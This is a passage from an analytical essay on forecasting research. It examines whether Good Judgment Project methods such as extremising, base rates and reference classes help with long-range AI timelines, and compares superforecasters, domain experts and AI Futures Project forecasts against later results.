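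These results make it unlikely that extremising worked only because GJP had tuned it to known answers. They can't rule out luck, since every question came from the same tournament, which may have happened to reward confidence. However, Lichtendahl and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, found that the best ways of combining forecasts did not always extremise the average. Their methods were more accurate than existing ones on two public datasets. Extremising seems sensible for a large group of people who know different things, but it is much harder to justify for a small group who have read the same material and discussed it.

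### Base rates

For forecasts further ahead, Satopää and colleagues suggest giving people relevant base rates to reduce their bias, then averaging their answers to reduce the noise. They did not test this. The most direct evidence on base rates in GJP's data comes from the fourth year, when trained people working alone could tick boxes to show which parts of the CHAMPS KNOW checklist they had used to explain a forecast. They submitted 6,714 explanations and tagged 69% of them. Chang and colleagues then averaged the Brier scores of the accompanying forecasts:

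| Tag | Explanations | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| Select the right questions | 330 | 0.26 |
| Power players | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| Hunt for information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Wildcards | 400 | 0.40 |
| Adjust and update | 1,239 | 0.44 |
| Norms and protocols | 847 | 0.44 |
| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
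| Post-mortem analysis | 88 | 1.04 |
| No tag | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| Untrained control group | 6,622 | 0.49 |

Comparison classes were the only item with a statistically significant link to better forecasts. Chang and colleagues thought this showed the value of the outside view, and the superforecaster Kokotajlo interviewed also thought it was perhaps the most important part of the training.

But Kokotajlo cautioned in a footnote that questions with a good reference class may simply be easier, which could greatly affect the scores. For example, whether a long-serving leader will stay in office for another month is an easy question, and past cases are easy to find. If an event has a 5% chance of happening, someone who correctly says 5% can expect a score of 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.10. If it has a 40% chance, someone who correctly says 40% can expect 0.48. Both forecasts are as good as anyone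 could make, yet the gap between their scores is larger than the gap between the comparison-class forecasts and the control group.

Chang and colleagues label the scores as standardised, which should remove differences in difficulty between questions. The numbers don't look standardised, because standardised scores would average about zero and these are all well above it. The significance tests may have used properly standardised scores. But they treated every explanation as independent, even though one person could write many explanations and many people could explain forecasts on the same question. People who look for comparison classes may also be better forecasters in other ways.

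The rest of the table gives more reasons for caution. Trained people's untagged forecasts scored better than their tagged ones taken together (0.37 against 0.42), so a tag did not in itself indicate a better forecast. The "other perspectives" tag was associated with significantly worse forecasts. Kokotajlo doesn't mention this result in his review, although he advises forecasters to seek out other views. Chang and colleagues explain the bad score for post-mortems by noting that people usually conduct them after a forecast has gone wrong. Other perspectives may have scored badly for a similar reason, if people look for them mainly when a question is difficult or contested. This item in the training also referred specifically to political perspectives, so the result is not a direct test of Kokotajlo's advice.

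If this explains the 0.63, the same kind of explanation could apply to the 0.17. The tags are consistent with base rates helping, but they don't show how much of the difference came from the method and how much from the questions. A trial that gave base rates to a random half of the forecasters on each question could separate the two. Chang and colleagues called for research that tests each part of the checklist separately.

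## Whether the findings carry over to long-range AI forecasts

GJP's evidence about base rates is uncertain even for GJP's own questions, which were about geopolitics and mostly closed within months. Advanced AI may be decades away, and it has no precedent. In his AI Impacts post, Kokotajlo conceded that the research "does not directly tell us anything" about how predictable AI is, or whether reference classes help to predict it. He recommended GJP's methods anyway, because they looked to him like general truth-finding skills rather than tricks specific to geopolitics or short periods.

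### The case for imitating GJP

His evidence was that people who did well on one sort of question tended to do well on others. Mellers, Stone and colleagues sorted the tournament's questions by region, by answer format and by how long they stayed open, and scored each forecaster separately on each group. The scores were positively correlated in all three comparisons. They also ran a factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden traits that could explain a set of correlations, and found that a single trait accounted for a large share of the differences between people.

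This is good evidence that forecasting skill isn't confined to one subject, such as Latin American elections. It is much weaker evidence about forecasts of AI in 2050, because none of the tournament's "long" questions in the first two years stayed open for more than 418 days. The result is also about people rather than methods, so it supports hiring a good forecaster for an unfamiliar subject more than copying that forecaster's checklist.

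The review argues that the methods would still be useful even if they work only over short periods, not decades, because 300 days' warning of an AI milestone is better than 100. More warning would help, but the figures come from geopolitical forecasting, and superforecasters might not have the same head start on AI.

### Forecasting several years ahead

Tetlock had studied longer-range forecasts before GJP. In a smaller tournament that ran from 1987 to 2003, he scored various kinds of experts on their calibration and on how well they distinguished events that happened from events that didn't. According to Kokotajlo, many experts did worse than random guessing, and all did worse than simple algorithms that extrapolated the trend in each case. Formal statistical models did even better than those algorithms. Among the experts, "foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, did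 better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything.

Accuracy also fell as forecasts looked further ahead. Tetlock wrote in *Superforecasting* that the experts' predictions "declined toward chance five years out", and that he knew of no evidence that anyone could forecast geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, beyond the obvious. He attributed this to small events, which can have large and unpredictable effects. If he is right, good forecasting habits may not help much with long-range questions, because little information available now would help predict the answers.

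Technology might be more predictable than politics in some respects. The superforecaster Kokotajlo interviewed guessed that the falling price of computing hardware or solar panels is fairly easy to predict, but that it is very hard to predict when a new technology will appear. Forecasting an AI timeline usually involves both kinds of prediction.

Tetlock proposes a method for distant questions called Bayesian question clustering. The forecaster looks for precise, near-term questions whose answers would be evidence about the distant one, then revises the distant probability as the answers come in. Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all office work by 2040, and thinks AI is twice as likely to reach a certain test score by 2028 if that is going to happen as if it isn't. If AI reaches the score, the odds rise from 1:4 to 2:4, and the probability rises from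 20% to about 33%.

Researchers can score the forecast about 2028, but they can't check the "twice as likely" claim until 2040, and people disagree about numbers like that. According to *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by the research group Epoch AI, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores on AI benchmarks (standard tests of what AI systems can do). But someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away, if they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. Epoch AI describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who expects human-level AI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away.

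When Kokotajlo wrote his review, Tetlock had not yet tested question clustering. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, but still lists long-range questions as an open problem for tournament methods. These questions are now an open problem for AI forecasters too. AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how the AIs' success declines on other kinds of question.

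### Reference classes and the "outside view"

Reference class forecasting is also hard to apply to AI because forecasters must decide what counts as a similar case. In a footnote, Kokotajlo quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who calls the resulting arguments "reference class tennis". One person treats AI as a new technology and compares it with earlier technologies, while another treats it as a new intelligent species and compares it with the rise of humans. More data won't settle the argument, because the two people disagree about which similarities matter. Yudkowsky concluded that people in this position have to think about causes first. He did not object to using base rates for familiar problems, such as planning Christmas shopping.

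Two years after the review, Kokotajlo changed his mind about part of his advice. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), he asked readers to stop using the term. He had noticed that people, himself included, used it for reference classes, but also for extrapolating trends, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or markets, adjusting for a suspected bias, and distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction. His list of things called the "inside view" was just as mixed, and one well-known model of AI timelines was on both lists. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

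He worried that people were using the authority of reference class forecasting to support these other methods. Someone who says that an AI catastrophe is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset of past cases or may just find the idea weird. He also objected to combining "outside" and "inside" estimates with weights chosen by intuition. He had sometimes done this himself, but he said it was neither Tetlock's advice nor the lesson of the tournaments.

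Kokotajlo gave up the term "outside view" but still liked reference classes and trend extrapolation. He thought every method on his lists was appropriate in some situations, as long as people said which one they were using. After a comment from Yudkowsky, he added that a reference class should have a larger sample and closer similarities than an ordinary analogy. He had used "outside view" loosely in his 2019 review. There he counted the success of trend extrapolation in Tetlock's early study as strong evidence for the outside view, although extending a trend in one case is different from finding the base rate across many cases.

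A reviewer on the forum LessWrong thought Kokotajlo had gone too far. The reviewer found the distinction useful and argued that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy", which is no reason to give them up. The reviewer added that tabooing a word was originally a way to remember what the concept was for, and thought the slogan had made conversations worse. Kokotajlo replied that the reviewer's milder advice, to consider saying something more specific, was "very sensible", but he stood by his original version. He had heard from others that the slogan helped, and suggested that ideally someone would poll the community.

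Another commenter kept using both terms, "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning about mechanisms, without assuming that science favours either. That seems reasonable. But GJP's training taught reference class forecasting, so its results can't support a forecast based on a feeling that something is too strange to happen.

### How forecasts about AI have scored

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, with Tetlock as one of the researchers, ran a tournament that comes closer to testing whether GJP's findings apply to AI. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about threats to humanity as late as 2100.

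By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the institute published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
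| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts gave the actual results two to four times as much probability as superforecasters did. On the Olympiad, both groups would still have scored badly. As yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' 2.3% would get a Brier score of 1.91 and the experts' 8.6% would get 1.67, where 2 is the worst possible score. The four results shouldn't count as four separate failures, because they all depended on how quickly language models improved over the same three years, and anyone who underestimated that would probably have missed all four. But *Artificial General Intelligence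 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites an earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, which found that AI experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH between 2021 and 2023.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters did worse on AI, but their better forecasts on climate technology partly offset this. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while experts expected $3.50, and it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while experts expected 600,000, and the real figure was about 10,000. Superforecasters expected slower change than experts did in both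 fields, which made them more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI. Their errors on AI therefore look more like a general tendency to expect slow change than a special weakness on AI.

It also undermines the review's fallback. If superforecasters saw AI milestones coming three times as far ahead as other people, they should have beaten the experts on these questions. (The experts were a stronger comparison group than GJP's regular forecasters. Educated members of the public did far worse than either group, at about the level of the third percentile of the tournament's participants.)

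Some of GJP's other lessons carried over better. Aggregation helped here too, as the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Simple algorithms also did well, as they had in Tetlock's early study. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule predicting no change or a rule predicting that current trends would continue, and the median forecast did not beat the trend rule either. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules.

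The tournament was less helpful about the long run. People's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100, so the scores can't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts were more worried than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of argument. GJP's teams could learn from news and from questions that closed within months, but people who disagree about 2100 get very little feedback of that kind.

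### Current forecasts of advanced AI

The institute now surveys a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026. Kokotajlo has meanwhile gone on to forecast AI with the AI Futures Project, whose newest timelines are in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from 10 November. The two groups seem to be decades apart, but they are forecasting different things:

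| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's panel | Artificial general intelligence (AGI): a commercial system outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 80% by 2100; if it happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably in 2027 |
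| AI Futures Project | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

The Superhuman AI Researcher is a milestone in a single field, so its date shouldn't be compared with the panel's 2050. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a closer match. It requires more skill than the panel's AGI, but the panel's AGI must be on sale at a limited price and counts only once most panellists agree that it exists. A footnote in the institute's post defines AGI differently, as outperforming the best humans at most non-physical work, so there is some doubt about which standard panellists had in mind. The AI Futures forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much.

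The panel's median years apply only if AGI arrives this century. Experts gave that an 80% chance and, if it does, a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. This implies roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. AI Futures gives something like an even chance of reaching a milestone that is harder in most respects before 2028, and the differences in definition can't explain a gap that large.

Six months of news might explain some of it. Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasts mainly because of a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was progressing about twice as fast as it had in the past, and guessed that AI itself had caused about 80% of the acceleration. But Kokotajlo already expected rapid progress when the panel answered. He had moved his median date for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep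 than its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Both groups use some of GJP's practices. The institute asks for precise probabilities, combines many people's answers and includes people with good forecasting records. It also repeats questions to see how views change. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, and experts raised theirs by 0.20. *Introducing LEAP* explains in its discussion that the organisers turned panellists' own lists of AI's cognitive limitations into a question for the next round, to make vague topics easier to score.

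The AI Futures Project relies more on breaking the problem into parts, extrapolating trends and comparing several models. One simple model extends the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which research to pursue, and puts the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September 2027. Another extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated, and gives late 2027. A third extends employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, and gives mid-2028. The agreement between these forecasts is limited reassurance, because much of the evidence comes from one company and the METR report, and errors in that shared evidence could make all of them wrong.

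The AI Futures Project also updates its forecasts often and checks its mistakes. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration it now infers from METR's report. Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved in both directions. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows his median year for AGI moving from 2027 to the end of 2029 during 2025. The project's forecasts then moved earlier again in 2026. GJP's more accurate forecasters tended to make small revisions, but Tetlock also advised making an occasional large one when the evidence calls for it. Whether this was such an occasion depends heavily on METR's estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times.

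None of the forecasts of AGI has resolved, but some of the panel's shorter-range forecasts are already out of date. The survey asked panellists how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated the figure for an Anthropic model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

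*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares more forecasts with results. Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel, predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and most other panellists expected a lower score. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. The largest miss was a long-range forecast from outside the panel. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although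 formal validation could take several years, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues made the opposite mistake in *AI 2027*, their 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. They were grading their own work, and the result depends on their method, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in the first place. But even 65% is closer than most forecasts came, and Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate.

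These results favour people who expected fast progress in AI's abilities, but they don't show how soon those abilities will transform the economy. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment so far. The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.
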